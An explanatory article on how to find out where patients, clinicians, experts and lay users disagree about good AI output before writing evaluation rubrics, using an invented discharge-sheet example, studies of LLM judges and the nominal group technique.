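# Finding out how users disagree about good output before writing AI evaluation criteria

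## What evaluation criteria are and how they come to hide disagreement

An evaluation criterion is a statement that an AI system's output can satisfy or fail, such as "names the drug's dose". Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and writing assistants, rely on criteria when no answer key exists. A program can check whether a sum is right, but it cannot check in the same way whether a letter is tactful or a medical summary is useful, so somebody has to write down what a good letter or summary contains. The stakeholders, who are the people who will use the system, be affected by it or answer for it, often mean different things by a good answer. A list of criteria can hide these differences from all of them, including the person who wrote the list.

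### The basic terms

A rubric is a set of criteria with weights or scales for scoring outputs. Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark essays. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, sorts them by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric produces one overall judgement. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, such as accuracy and tone, and an atomic rubric breaks quality down into yes-or-no questions.

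Human readers can apply a rubric, but they are slow and expensive. Developers therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs against the rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a judge answer yes or no to each criterion and then combined the answers like this:

score = (total weight of the criteria the output satisfies) ÷ (total weight of all the criteria)

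They gave an "essential" criterion a weight of 1.0, an "important" one 0.7 and an "optional" one 0.3. An answer that met one essential and one important criterion but missed an optional one would score 1.7 ÷ 2.0, or 0.85. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked somewhat better overall, but it left the weighting to the judge, so nobody could see how much each criterion counted.

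Developers can also do without written criteria. They show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and train a model on the answers. The result is a reward model, which gives any output a numerical score. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, set out the usual assumption behind it, which is that the chance of a person preferring output A to output B depends only on the gap between their scores:

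P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A has a 50% chance of being chosen when the scores are equal and about a 73% chance when it leads by one point. The criteria here exist only in the minds of the people who chose.

A reward specification determines which outputs training reinforces. It may be a rubric, a reward model or a set of rules. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most here, a model produces several answers to the same prompt, the reward specification gives each one a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

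### One rubric, two uses

A developer can use the same criteria to measure a model and to train it. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, which documents a service the company is now winding down, states that training uses the same graders as evaluation and that the model ends up optimised for "your grader's understanding of quality".

Gunjal and colleagues did something similar with HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 clinical conversations for which physicians had written rubrics. They trained a small model on 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 34.8% when trained with the physicians' rubrics and 23.9% when the judge that rewarded it in training had no rubric. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a smaller trial on 402 prompts from *AdvancedIF* (2025), a benchmark of how well models follow complex instructions. Training on the rubrics raised the average score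 on held-back prompts from 0.756 to 0.795, but the researchers also used those prompts to choose which version of the model to keep, which may slightly exaggerate the gain.

Using the same criteria for training and evaluation makes a one-sided rubric more harmful. If the criteria favour one group's idea of a good answer, training moves the model towards that idea, and the evaluation then scores the change as an improvement.

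### An invented example: the discharge sheet

In this invented example, a hospital is building an assistant that writes discharge instructions, the sheet a patient takes home. Patients want the sheet to list every side effect of their medicines, while clinicians want a short page with only the dangerous ones. The assistant drafts two versions for a man going home with lisinopril, a blood-pressure tablet.

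The long sheet runs to three pages and begins:

> Take one 10 mg lisinopril tablet every morning. Call an ambulance if your face, lips or tongue swell or you have trouble breathing. Call the ward if you faint. Other possible side effects are dizziness, headache, a dry cough, tiredness, diarrhoea, nausea, a rash, changes in taste …

It carries on in this way to the end of the manufacturer's list. The short sheet fits on one page, and this is all it has on the drug:

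> Take one 10 mg lisinopril tablet every morning. Call an ambulance if your face, lips or tongue swell or you have trouble breathing. Call the ward if you faint.

Suppose that each group writes a rubric and spreads ten points of weight over it.

| Criterion | Weight in the patients' rubric | Weight in the clinicians' rubric | Long sheet | Short sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the drug's dose | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
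| Says which symptoms need urgent help | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists every known side effect | 5 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Lists only the dangerous side effects | 0 | 3 | No | Yes |
| Fits on one page | 0 | 2 | No | Yes |

The long sheet scores 1.0 and the short sheet 0.5 on the patients' rubric, and the scores are reversed on the clinicians' rubric. Nobody misapplied either rubric, and a second or third judge would get the same numbers. A hospital that had only one of these rubrics would see a clear winner and no sign that patients and clinicians disagree.

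Real patients and clinicians do differ over this, though less neatly, because patients can also disagree with each other. In the interviews for *Addressing challenges in information-provision*, a study of oncologists and women with advanced breast cancer, most patients wanted to hear about alarming side effects. Some wanted the full list, while others wanted only the common effects, the ones relevant to them, or a few. One woman said that she would never have started treatment if she had seen the whole list, and that in hindsight she was glad she had started.

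The clinicians' reasons for wanting a short page are mixed too. *The Nocebo Effect*, a review of how expecting harm can produce it, notes that telling patients a treatment may cause headaches can itself cause them. This is a medical reason to list fewer side effects, although the review also says clinicians must disclose severe ones whatever the patient prefers. Both invented rubrics are consistent with that requirement. In *Barriers and Enablers to Shared Decision Making in Psychiatric Medication Management*, psychiatrists said they told patients less because they lacked time. Some also acknowledged that a short discussion could be a way to get patients to accept the medication. A clinician could ask for a short page for any of these reasons, and the criterion "fits on one page" doesn't record which.

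### From a loose idea to a score

Social scientists have long had to measure things whose meaning people dispute, such as democracy or ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators of AI face the same task and should borrow social scientists' method. They adapt a four-level framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier.

The process starts with the background concept, which is everything people understand by a word such as "helpful". Systematisation narrows this to an explicit definition of what to look for and why. Operationalisation turns the definition into an instrument, such as a rubric, instructions for human labellers or a prompt for an LLM judge. People then apply the instrument to outputs to get scores. At each stage, they should also go back and question whether the result still reflects what they meant.

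For the hospital, the background concept is a helpful discharge sheet. One systematised version might read, "A helpful sheet enables the patient to take the medicine correctly and to recognise every effect it may have." Another might end "and to recognise an emergency". Clinicians would object to the first version and patients to the second, and neither group would need to know anything about language models to object. Wallach and colleagues make the same point with a measure of text that demeans social groups. The measure counts patterns of language such as comparing a group to an animal. Members of these groups might point out that it omits a pattern they know well, calling people with disabilities "inspirational".

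Machine-learning teams often go straight from a loose idea to an instrument without defining the idea first. Somebody at the hospital might write the single criterion "Explains the side effects the patient needs to know about." Patients and clinicians would both approve it, even though they disagree about what the patient needs to know. Whoever writes the scoring notes or the judge's prompt then makes that decision. Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) observe in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* that such choices become part of the instrument, where only people with technical expertise can examine them. To avoid this, they took a written definition of the harm they call erasure to workshops before anyone built an instrument from it.

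If the person who writes the instrument also leaves the matter open, the labellers have to settle it. Wallach and colleagues point out that StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping in language models, give only a high-level definition of a stereotype. The crowdworkers who worked on them had to rely on their own understanding, and might have disagreed about whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

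The same thing happened in early work on training chatbots from human feedback. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When choosing between two responses, the crowdworkers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. We can't tell from that figure how much of the mismatch came from different ideas of helpfulness and how much from carelessness. Either way, the researchers used the choices to train a reward model, then used its scores to train the assistant.

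OpenAI's researchers gave their labellers fuller instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they acknowledge that the model was therefore learning their own preferences as well as the labellers'. If a labeller had asked whether a discharge sheet should mention a dry cough, one researcher's reply could have set the rule for the whole dataset.

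### Why more criteria do not bring the dispute into view

Putting everybody's criteria into one rubric doesn't settle the disagreement. If the hospital used all five rows of the table without weights, the long sheet would do better on one disputed criterion and the short sheet on two, and the rubric would give no way to choose between them.

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied what LLM judges do when a rubric doesn't settle which answer is better. In their example, one answer about getting to a campus gives two options with costs, and the other gives a single brief recommendation. The first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights and loses by the same margin under another, and both sets fit the rubric. The researchers use the term "silent value completion" for when a judge picks a winner anyway without stating the trade-off its choice depends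 on.

To test for it, the researchers told judges which answer had won each criterion. The judges were to name a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and otherwise to report the case as undecided. The instructions expressly banned going by the majority of criteria. Six openly available models, running without step-by-step reasoning, still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases a model picked the same answer after the researchers swapped the order of the two, and it was always the answer that had won more criteria.

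A judge with that habit would choose the hospital's short sheet, because the clinicians' wish takes up two rows of the table and the patients' wish only one. A detail of drafting would then have settled a question about what patients should know. If someone had split "lists every known side effect" into common effects and rare ones, the count would have been tied at two rows each.

Stronger judges reduce this problem but don't remove it. When given a rule to follow, the three models that Pan and colleagues tested with reasoning switched on broke it only twice in 9,720 judgements. But when the judges had to read the answers themselves and the rubric didn't cover trade-offs, the reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol did not state the trade-off it made in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. Better reasoning helps a judge apply the hospital's rule, but not work out which rule the hospital would have chosen.

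The final score shows none of this. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three students of Korean language and literature marked 30 essays on a 100-point rubric, and the essays by language models had higher pooled totals. The researchers took this as evidence of what the rubric rewards, not as proof of better writing in every respect. They recommend reporting which criteria produce the gap and where readers disagree. This is sound advice, but it applies only after the rubric exists, when readers can disagree only about the criteria it includes.

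Teams that discuss definitions earlier do not always reach agreement. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 practitioners who build products on language models, ten of whom described trouble agreeing on what their evaluation was for. One of them called a meeting to sort out terms and found that "we were all talking about completely different things". The designers and product managers meant the user's experience, and the AI engineers meant something else. The group settled on "groundedness", whether an answer rests on the customer's documents, because it was the option people rejected least. Everyone at that meeting worked on the product, but a hospital would also have to hear from patients, who are not present when engineers write the rubric.

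*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a checklist for people who use LLM judges, suggests asking what any set of criteria misses and whose values it embeds. The rubric's author can rarely answer these questions alone. Before writing a rubric, the hospital has to work out how to find out where its patients and clinicians differ, including on points that neither group would think to raise. It then has to decide whether to keep each difference in the criteria, perhaps by scoring the sheet according to what the individual patient has asked for, or to settle it, perhaps by giving one person the authority to choose.

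## Whom to ask and what to show them

Before holding a meeting or sending out a questionnaire, the organiser has to decide which groups to include, how many people to ask from each, whether to hear the groups separately, and whether to show people any outputs before asking them for criteria. These choices limit what any later method can find. If the hospital invites only clinicians, no voting procedure will reveal that patients want a full list of side effects.

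### Which groups to include

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, compared the criteria that experts, lay users and language models wrote for the same tasks in nutrition and mathematics teaching. They recruited five experts and five lay users in each field. The nutrition experts were registered dietitians with an average of twelve years' experience, and the teaching experts were licensed mathematics teachers with an average of eight. The lay users had all been clients of a dietitian or nutritionist, or students with a tutor or teaching assistant. The five language models, all since superseded, were GPT-4o, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

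The human participants worked individually, in 90-minute video interviews, on three prompts from their field. They first wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, which took about ten minutes. They then read three outputs from different models and spent about 15 minutes revising their criteria and adding new ones. These are some of the criteria they and the models wrote, in paraphrase:

| Task | An expert's criterion | A lay user's criterion | A model's criterion |
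|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a breakfast cereal | Has under 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and for protein | Lists every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Assesses the added sugar in detail |
| Advise a woman with Crohn's disease, a bowel condition | Gives a daily fluid target worked out from body weight | Explains what Crohn's disease is and what it does | Offers clear dietary advice suited to a 25-year-old woman with the disease |
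| Give a student a hint about an equation | Suggests other ways to solve it | Goes through the steps from the beginning and points out where the student is | Guides the student without solving the whole problem |

The experts added professional knowledge that wasn't in the prompt. The lay users cared more about understanding and using the answer, so they asked for plain words, clear headings and affordable food. The models mostly restated the prompt.

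Before seeing any outputs, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 criteria each about diet safety, but none about whether the answer was understandable or well laid out. The lay users in nutrition averaged 0.6 about understandability and 1.8 about layout, but wrote none about diet safety, even after reading the outputs. Five people are too few to show what dietitians or their clients want in general, but these results show that a whole group can miss something another group thinks of immediately.

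The hospital therefore needs to ask both patients and clinicians. It should also consider asking relatives who manage someone else's tablets and the ward staff who answer the phone when a sheet is unclear.

### How many people to ask, and whether to hear groups apart

One representative per group is not enough, because members of a group disagree with each other. One of the mathematics teachers wrote that an explanation of quadratic equations should not describe what the discriminant does (the part of the formula that shows how many real solutions there are). Another wanted the explanation to cover what the discriminant implies. If the researchers had interviewed only one of them, they would have mistaken that teacher's preference for the view of teachers as a group.

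Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found the same kind of variety on a much larger scale. They analysed 1,500 open answers from PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot preferences from crowdworkers in 75 countries. The survey asked people to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave, and to describe in two to five sentences what it should and shouldn't do.

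Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people who explained what they meant by truth meant different things. Some wanted every side of a question so they could form their own opinion. Others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group mentioned science, peer review or fact-checking. Some asked for knowledge even if it was unpopular, which could conflict with a request for expert consensus. All these people could approve the criterion "is truthful", just as the hospital's patients and clinicians could approve "explains the side effects the patient needs to know about".

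Other topics divided people openly. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it, while the rest had mixed feelings. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, meaning limits on what the AI will discuss or do, 65% wanted them and 23% objected. People also attached conditions to what they wanted. One didn't want abusive language "unless expressly requested", and many wanted the AI to behave differently at work than in storytelling. These answers are a starting point for conditional criteria, which apply only to a stated kind of user or situation.

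The percentages are rough. Answers averaged 40 words, so they record what came to mind first, and someone who didn't mention accuracy may have taken it for granted. The respondents were all English-speaking crowdworkers. Classifying the answers also took judgement. Two people who coded the same sample had a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The finding that people hold opposing views still stands, because those views appear in the answers themselves.

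A little arithmetic helps in deciding how many people to ask. Suppose that a share p of a group holds some view, and the organiser picks n members of the group at random. The chance of including at least one person who holds the view is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A panel of five has a 76% chance of including someone who holds a view shared by a quarter of the group, but only a 23% chance if one person in twenty holds it. To reach 95%, the organiser would need 11 people in the first case and 59 in the second. About one PRISM respondent in twenty objected to human-like AI, so a panel of five would probably have missed that objection. These figures are optimistic, because volunteers aren't a random sample and the person who holds the view still has to mention it. A handful of interviews can reveal the main differences within a group, but finding minority views takes a larger survey. The size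 of each group also matters if the organiser pools everyone's votes, because the larger group can then outvote the smaller.

There is less evidence on whether to interview the groups separately. Szymanski and colleagues interviewed everyone individually, so no client had to contradict a dietitian, but they did not compare this with a mixed meeting. For the hospital, separate first sessions look safer. A patient may hesitate to ask for every side effect to be listed in front of a consultant who has just called the list alarming, and a doctor may be reluctant to admit in front of patients that a short page saves time.

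Separate sessions also have a drawback, because two groups may not notice when they describe the same wish differently or use the same words to mean different things. The groups should at least read each other's criteria afterwards and ask each other what the criteria mean.

### Whether to show outputs first

People's criteria change when they see outputs. The dietitians in Szymanski and colleagues' study had no criteria about understandability or layout before reading the three outputs. Afterward, they averaged 4.2 each about understandability and 1.4 about layout. Many of the new criteria were reactions to faults. When an output recommended weight-loss diets that one dietitian considered harmful, she added a criterion that ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling by name. Lay users reacted to gaps in the outputs, for instance by asking for a calorie threshold.

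Shankar and colleagues (2024) named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, turns them into automatic checks and compares the checks with the user's own grades. Nine developers used it to evaluate a model that picked out well-known names from 100 tweets. Five of them showed two kinds of drift. They wanted to add criteria when they came across a new type of bad output, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two of the five at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items were proper nouns.

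Looking at outputs also exposed a difference that the wording had hidden. All the developers had a criterion against hashtags. One meant that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the model should not pick out Nike at all. Another wanted the model to list Nike, but without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag character, and it matched only the second developer's grades.

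Shankar and colleagues report that people needed criteria to grade outputs, but also had to grade outputs to work out their criteria. The researchers doubt that more time would have solved this, because participants were adapting their criteria to what the model did and could change them again for a different model. If they are right, it seems impossible to write criteria before building a system.

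The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. In the nutrition and mathematics study, the experts wrote many of their most specific criteria, including sugar limits and fibre targets, from the prompt alone. All the groups wrote roughly as many criteria before seeing outputs as after.

People's priorities may also be steadier than their scores. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Their overall ratings were only moderately consistent (an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect), but the relative importance they gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility remained stable. They worked from a fixed list of eight qualities, so the experiment could not show whether they would have thought of new ones. Still, the results suggest that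 an organiser can ask early what matters to people and set the exact pass mark later.

People can look at outputs before anyone has built the system. Szymanski and colleagues got their outputs by giving the prompts to general-purpose models. The hospital could do the same, or a nurse could write a long sheet and a short one by hand. Two of the nine EvalGen users graded between five and ten outputs before choosing criteria, and both found it very useful. Another user, who hadn't done so, said, "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first." Neither team tested how many outputs are enough.

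Drift is therefore a reason to show people a few varied outputs early and to revise the criteria once the real system is running. After each revision, someone has to score the earlier outputs again, or the old and new scores won't be comparable. Many tools still make revising criteria harder than it should be. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a scoring tool called Attune, lists several that require users to specify their criteria upfront.

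Showing people outputs also reveals preferences that general questions miss. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses another part of PRISM, in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities, such as factuality and safety, mattered to them and then rated chatbot responses from 1 to 100. The survey had no question about length, but among responses to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating about 5.6 points higher, the strongest association of any feature the researchers measured.

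People who said they valued a quality did favour models that others had rated highly on it, so their stated priorities carried some information, but little about concrete features. Comments on actual responses were more informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. Similarly, a hospital that knows a patient ranked "completeness" first on a questionnaire still knows little about whether that patient would find three pages too long.

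People who are shown outputs may start to want whatever they have just seen. Szymanski and colleagues found that the criteria of experts, lay users and models converged in the second phase, often on features of the outputs in front of them. After seeing an output that began with the verdict that a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian added a criterion that the answer should come right away. Experts began to ask for bulleted lists and encouragement. Some models' criteria included the sugar content only after it had appeared in an output, whereas a dietitian had asked for it from the start. The researchers question how much of this was a real change in standards and how much was a response to three particular outputs.

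Groups that have all read the same three outputs may agree only because of them, which would hide the disagreement the organiser is looking for. It is best to follow the researchers' order, in which people see only the prompt and write down what they want, then read the outputs and write again. Keeping both sets of criteria lets the organiser see which ones people had before reading the outputs and which they added afterwards.

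The outputs should also differ on the points people might disagree about. If the hospital showed only one-page sheets, patients might notice the missing side effects, but clinicians would have no reason to explain what is wrong with three-page sheets.

For routine use, Szymanski and colleagues instead recommend asking experts before any outputs exist, and again afterwards if there is money, but gathering lay users' criteria only later, during usability testing. This saves effort and makes sense if lay users mainly contribute views on presentation, but it is a poor way to find disagreements about substance. The clinicians would decide which side effects belonged on the sheet before anyone asked the patients, leaving the patients to comment on its headings. Lay users in the study also raised matters of substance. Before seeing any outputs, those in nutrition wrote an average of 5.4 criteria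 each about dietary information, slightly more than the dietitians' 5.0.

### When someone else speaks for the stakeholders

Organisers who are short of time often write the criteria themselves and ask experts to correct them. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that did this. One of the researchers spent 12 weeks in 2025 with three developers building a chatbot at an American university to advise instructors on teaching. The developers drafted criteria from online guides to good practice and found them too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid teaching experts, who could edit the draft in a shared document.

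The experts made only minor edits, clarifying wording and scales. The researchers attributed this to the set-up, because the experts couldn't change a criterion and immediately see how an LLM judge would apply it. Some also found it hard to remember that they were assessing the criteria and not the chatbot. One would have liked to see the draft beforehand, to have time to connect it with their own work.

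The draft may have been part of the problem, since it had already set the topic of discussion. The dietitians and mathematics teachers in the other study started with an empty list and wrote detailed requirements of their own. The two studies differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove anything, but starting with an empty list takes very little effort.

The experts' influence shrank further after the workshops. They found rating whole conversations tedious, so the developers took over, reasoning that they now had a fair idea of how the experts would judge. The developers also reconsidered the criteria. The technical lead explained that if most scores on a criterion were perfect, it might not be important, and the team would try another. This is a reasonable way to choose criteria for telling two models apart, but not for recording what people need. For example, almost any discharge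 sheet will name the drug's dose, but the hospital should still keep the dose as a criterion.

Students, who would feel the effects of the chatbot's advice in class, took no part in the workshops. Experts can only partly speak for the people they serve. The dietitians thought about their clients and wanted the AI to ask about a person's dietary history and preferences. But they wrote about whether a client would understand the answer only after they saw outputs, while lay users raised this from the start.

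Some developers ask a language model to write the criteria instead. This is quick, and the results can look convincing. Eight of the nine EvalGen users were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted. But model-written rubrics have done worse in comparisons with human ones. In *RubricBench* (2026), the best method for generating rubrics recovered only 53.8% of the criteria in the human versions, even though people had supplied its high-level criteria. Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics cites a test on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judging accuracy by an average of 27%. The models' rubrics favoured surface features such as format and length, and extra computation did not close the gap. In *RubricRAG* (2026), rubrics that models wrote without examples could capture the general intent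 but lacked the clinical detail of human ones.

Asking a model to role-play a patient doesn't solve this. Chen, Zheng and Zhu cite a benchmark in which language models, given people's demographic profiles, predicted individual survey answers no better than simpler methods without a language model. A newer model might better predict what patients usually want, but the hospital would still not know which of its own patients want the full list of side effects, or why. A model's suggestions are more useful after people have written their own criteria, when the organiser can ask each group whether the suggestions include anything the group left out.

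## Running a meeting with the nominal group technique

The nominal group technique is a structured meeting in which people write down ideas alone, share them in turn, clarify them and vote in private. The management researchers André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven described it in 1971 as a way to identify problems and plan programmes. Boddy explains in *The Nominal Group Technique* (2012) that the name comes from the first stage, when people work separately in the same room and so are a group in name only.

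An ordinary meeting is easier to arrange, but Boddy describes several ways it can lose ideas. People defer to anyone they think of as senior, say things that make them look good, and have to wait while others talk. He cites a laboratory experiment in which focus groups came up with only about half as many ideas as the same number of people working alone. More ideas don't always mean more disagreements, but the hospital can discuss only the differences that people mention.

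### The steps and what they prevent

*Nominal Group Technique* (Dunham, 1998) gives a script for a 90-minute meeting with five to nine people at each table. The leader begins by showing everyone a single written question and reading it aloud. Dunham warns leaders not to explain the question in so much detail that they suggest answers. If the hospital's leader says "for example, it might leave out a side effect", half the table will probably write that down.

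Groups usually use the technique to find solutions. The example in NIATx's *Nominal Group Technique How-To* (2025) is how to raise attendance at a family programme. To get criteria for AI output, the hospital could ask, "What would make this answer unacceptable to you?" If it asked what makes a good discharge sheet, people would offer words like "clear" and "complete", which patients and clinicians can all accept. Asking what is unacceptable makes them name a fault, which is easy to turn into a statement that a sheet can satisfy or fail. The words "to you" discourage clinicians from guessing what patients want.

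Once people have a sheet in front of them, they may think only of its faults, so the leader should ask the question once before handing out the long and short sheets and once after. *Methodological reflections to support good practice in using nominal group techniques*, which draws on studies in palliative care, recommends testing the question in a pilot meeting.

Adding a second question makes the meeting much longer, because the group has to repeat all the steps. *Developing Quality of Medication Error Reports (QoMER)* describes a meeting held in Birmingham in 2024 to set quality criteria for the reports that health workers write after a medication error. The researchers asked people to describe an ideal report, and then asked how to score one. The session lasted six hours, including an hour's break. The task was much like the hospital's, though it didn't involve AI.

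After hearing the question, everyone writes answers in silence, including the leader. Dunham allows five minutes and NIATx allows up to 15. Nobody can interrupt, copy a senior colleague or steer the group towards the first idea that comes up.

The leader then goes round the table, taking one idea from each person in turn and writing it on a flip chart in that person's exact words. Anyone can pass and rejoin later, and nobody may comment yet. This stops a talkative person from presenting six ideas in a row and gets quiet people used to speaking. *Documentless Assessments Using Nominal Group Interviews* (2026), which adapts the method for interviews with practitioners, quotes the technique's inventors as observing that by the second or third round everyone is "an achieved participant in the group".

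Dunham tells people not to repeat an idea that is already on the chart, unless theirs has a different emphasis. The leader of the hospital's meeting should stress this exception. If a doctor has said "explains the side effects" and a patient has written "explains the side effects, even the rare ones", the hospital needs to hear the patient's version too, because it adds the rare side effects.

Next, the group discusses each idea briefly, in order. People can ask what it means, give reasons for it or say that they disagree, but the leader moves them on before an argument develops, so that one controversial idea doesn't use up all the time. In Dunham's version, anyone may explain an idea and its author doesn't have to. That spares shy people from having to speak, but a pharmacist who explains a patient's criterion may change its meaning without noticing, so the leader should at least ask the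 author whether the explanation is right.

The vote comes last. Each person picks the five most important ideas and writes each one on a card. They give 5 points to the most important and 1 to the least important, then give out the 4, the 2 and the 3. The leader shuffles everybody's cards together before counting them. In *Documentless Assessments*, participants instead turn over their voting cards at the same moment and then explain their votes. This prevents copying but lets everyone see how the others voted, so shuffling is safer for a patient sitting opposite a consultant.

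### A worked vote

Suppose the hospital's patients and clinicians have each drawn up criteria in separate sessions. Three patients and four clinicians then meet to vote on the combined list. The table shows the points each person gave.

| Criterion | Patients | Clinicians | Total | People who gave it points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says which symptoms need urgent help | 4, 4, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 33 | 7 |
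| Names the drug's dose | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 4, 3, 3 | 22 | 7 |
| Lists only the dangerous side effects | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 3, 4, 4 | 15 | 4 |
| Gives a phone number for questions | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 14 | 7 |
| Lists every known side effect | 5, 5, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 14 | 3 |
| Fits on one page | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Explains medical words | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |

The phone number and the full list of side effects each got 14 points. All seven people ranked the phone number fourth. The three patients ranked the full list first or second, and no clinician gave it any points. Somebody who saw only the totals would treat the two criteria as equally popular. If the hospital adopted the five criteria with the most points, its rubric would also reward a sheet both for listing every side effect and for listing only the dangerous ones.

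The organiser therefore needs to report the spread of points beside each total. A common measure is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Both criteria have a mean of 2 points per person, but the standard deviation is 0 for the phone number and about 2.3 for the full list. With only seven voters, it's simpler to print all the points, as the table does. Shuffling the cards would hide which points came from patients and which from clinicians, but people can mark their cards "P" or "C" without giving their names.

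Even the full set of points doesn't show why a criterion got zero. The clinicians may have given the full list no points because they think it harms patients, because they don't mind either way, or because they ranked it sixth. The technique doesn't let them vote against a criterion, so after the vote the leader could ask everyone to mark privately any criterion they would object to having in the rubric. If no patient objects to "fits on one page", the hospital has one fewer dispute than it would appear from the table.

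### Workshops on the meaning of erasure

No published project appears to have used the technique to write criteria for an AI system's output. In *Probing Experts' Perspectives on AI-Assisted Public Speaking Training* (2025), coaches spent five minutes writing down ideas for future training systems and later voted for their favourite. For *Nurses’ Perspectives on Evidence Dissemination Barriers and Large Language Model–Based Support*, 22 nurses voted on 13 things a language model could do for them. Both groups were deciding what a system should do, not how to judge whether it had done it well. The nurses' first choice was "evidence-based, high-quality question-answering", but someone would still need to find out what each nurse means by high quality.

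The closest documented practice is a series of six workshops that Nguyen and colleagues held in New York. Each lasted two hours and had about four participants, for 23 in total. The workshops were about erasure, which Corvi and colleagues (2025) had defined as speech that makes social groups seem more alike than they are, in a way that disempowers them and reinforces a harmful hierarchy. Corvi and colleagues had also listed 12 patterns of such speech, including denying that a group exists and playing down its suffering.

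The participants began by writing down examples from their own experience, before the facilitators used the word "erasure". They then proposed definitions and made up more examples. Next, they labelled 40 short remarks as erasure, as harmful in some other way or as harmless. The last two labels were for counterexamples. The facilitators waited until then to hand out a simplified version of Corvi and colleagues' definition and ask for criticism. The workshops ended with edge cases, such as a story generator that writes only heterosexual romances although nobody has asked for them.

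The researchers had settled on this order after four pilots. When they presented the patterns at the start of one pilot, people found them too complicated. Labelling remarks after reading the definition felt like a comprehension test, and people worried about getting the answers right.

Participants supported much of the definition. They agreed that erasure affects whole groups and reinforces existing disadvantages, and they came up with examples of six of the 12 patterns on their own. They accepted the other six when they saw them, but this is weaker support because Nguyen and colleagues found that people who are shown a definition tend to say it looks reasonable.

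Participants disagreed about what counts as erasure. Many labelled "No one has held a white man back" as harmful but not erasure, because they doubted that a dominant group could be erased. They also distinguished between kinds of exclusion, saying that limiting an event to women was not erasure unless the announcement added that trans women were invading women's spaces. Some asked whether it matters who is speaking, and how to answer that when the speaker is an AI system.

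People also disagreed about neutral answers to hateful prompts. One person thought AI systems should be neutral tools that avoid moral positions. Another wanted them to follow the ethics of a professional in the relevant field, and a third argued that neutrality is itself political.

Participants also described harms that the definition didn't cover. One was failing to credit a group for its cultural contributions, which Nguyen and colleagues propose adding to the definition. Another appears only across many outputs. One participant reasoned that a single heterosexual love story erases nobody, but that it would be erasure if the system still assumed a heterosexual couple after 100 prompts. A rubric that scores one output at a time can't detect this.

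Nguyen and colleagues recommend at least three of their activities: collecting people's own experiences, labelling examples and criticising the definition. They advise facilitators to encourage disagreement, to use natural examples without technical terms, and to ask directly what is missing or unclear. They advise against asking "Is this erasure?" In one pilot, participants said that having to decide whether each other's examples counted "felt bad". Asking when, for whom and under what conditions something might be erasure worked better. The hospital could ask, "When would a full list of side effects be the wrong thing to give someone?" A patient might answer that she would want the full list, but not on the day she goes home, which is already close to a conditional criterion.

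A nominal group starts with an empty list and ends with a ranking, while these workshops tested an existing definition and had no vote. The facilitators encouraged longer discussion, and the researchers then compared the transcripts with the definition to find matches, conflicts and gaps. This takes more work than counting cards, but it records people's reasons. The hospital could borrow the labelling exercise and have everyone mark the long and short sheets as acceptable or unacceptable before voting on criteria.

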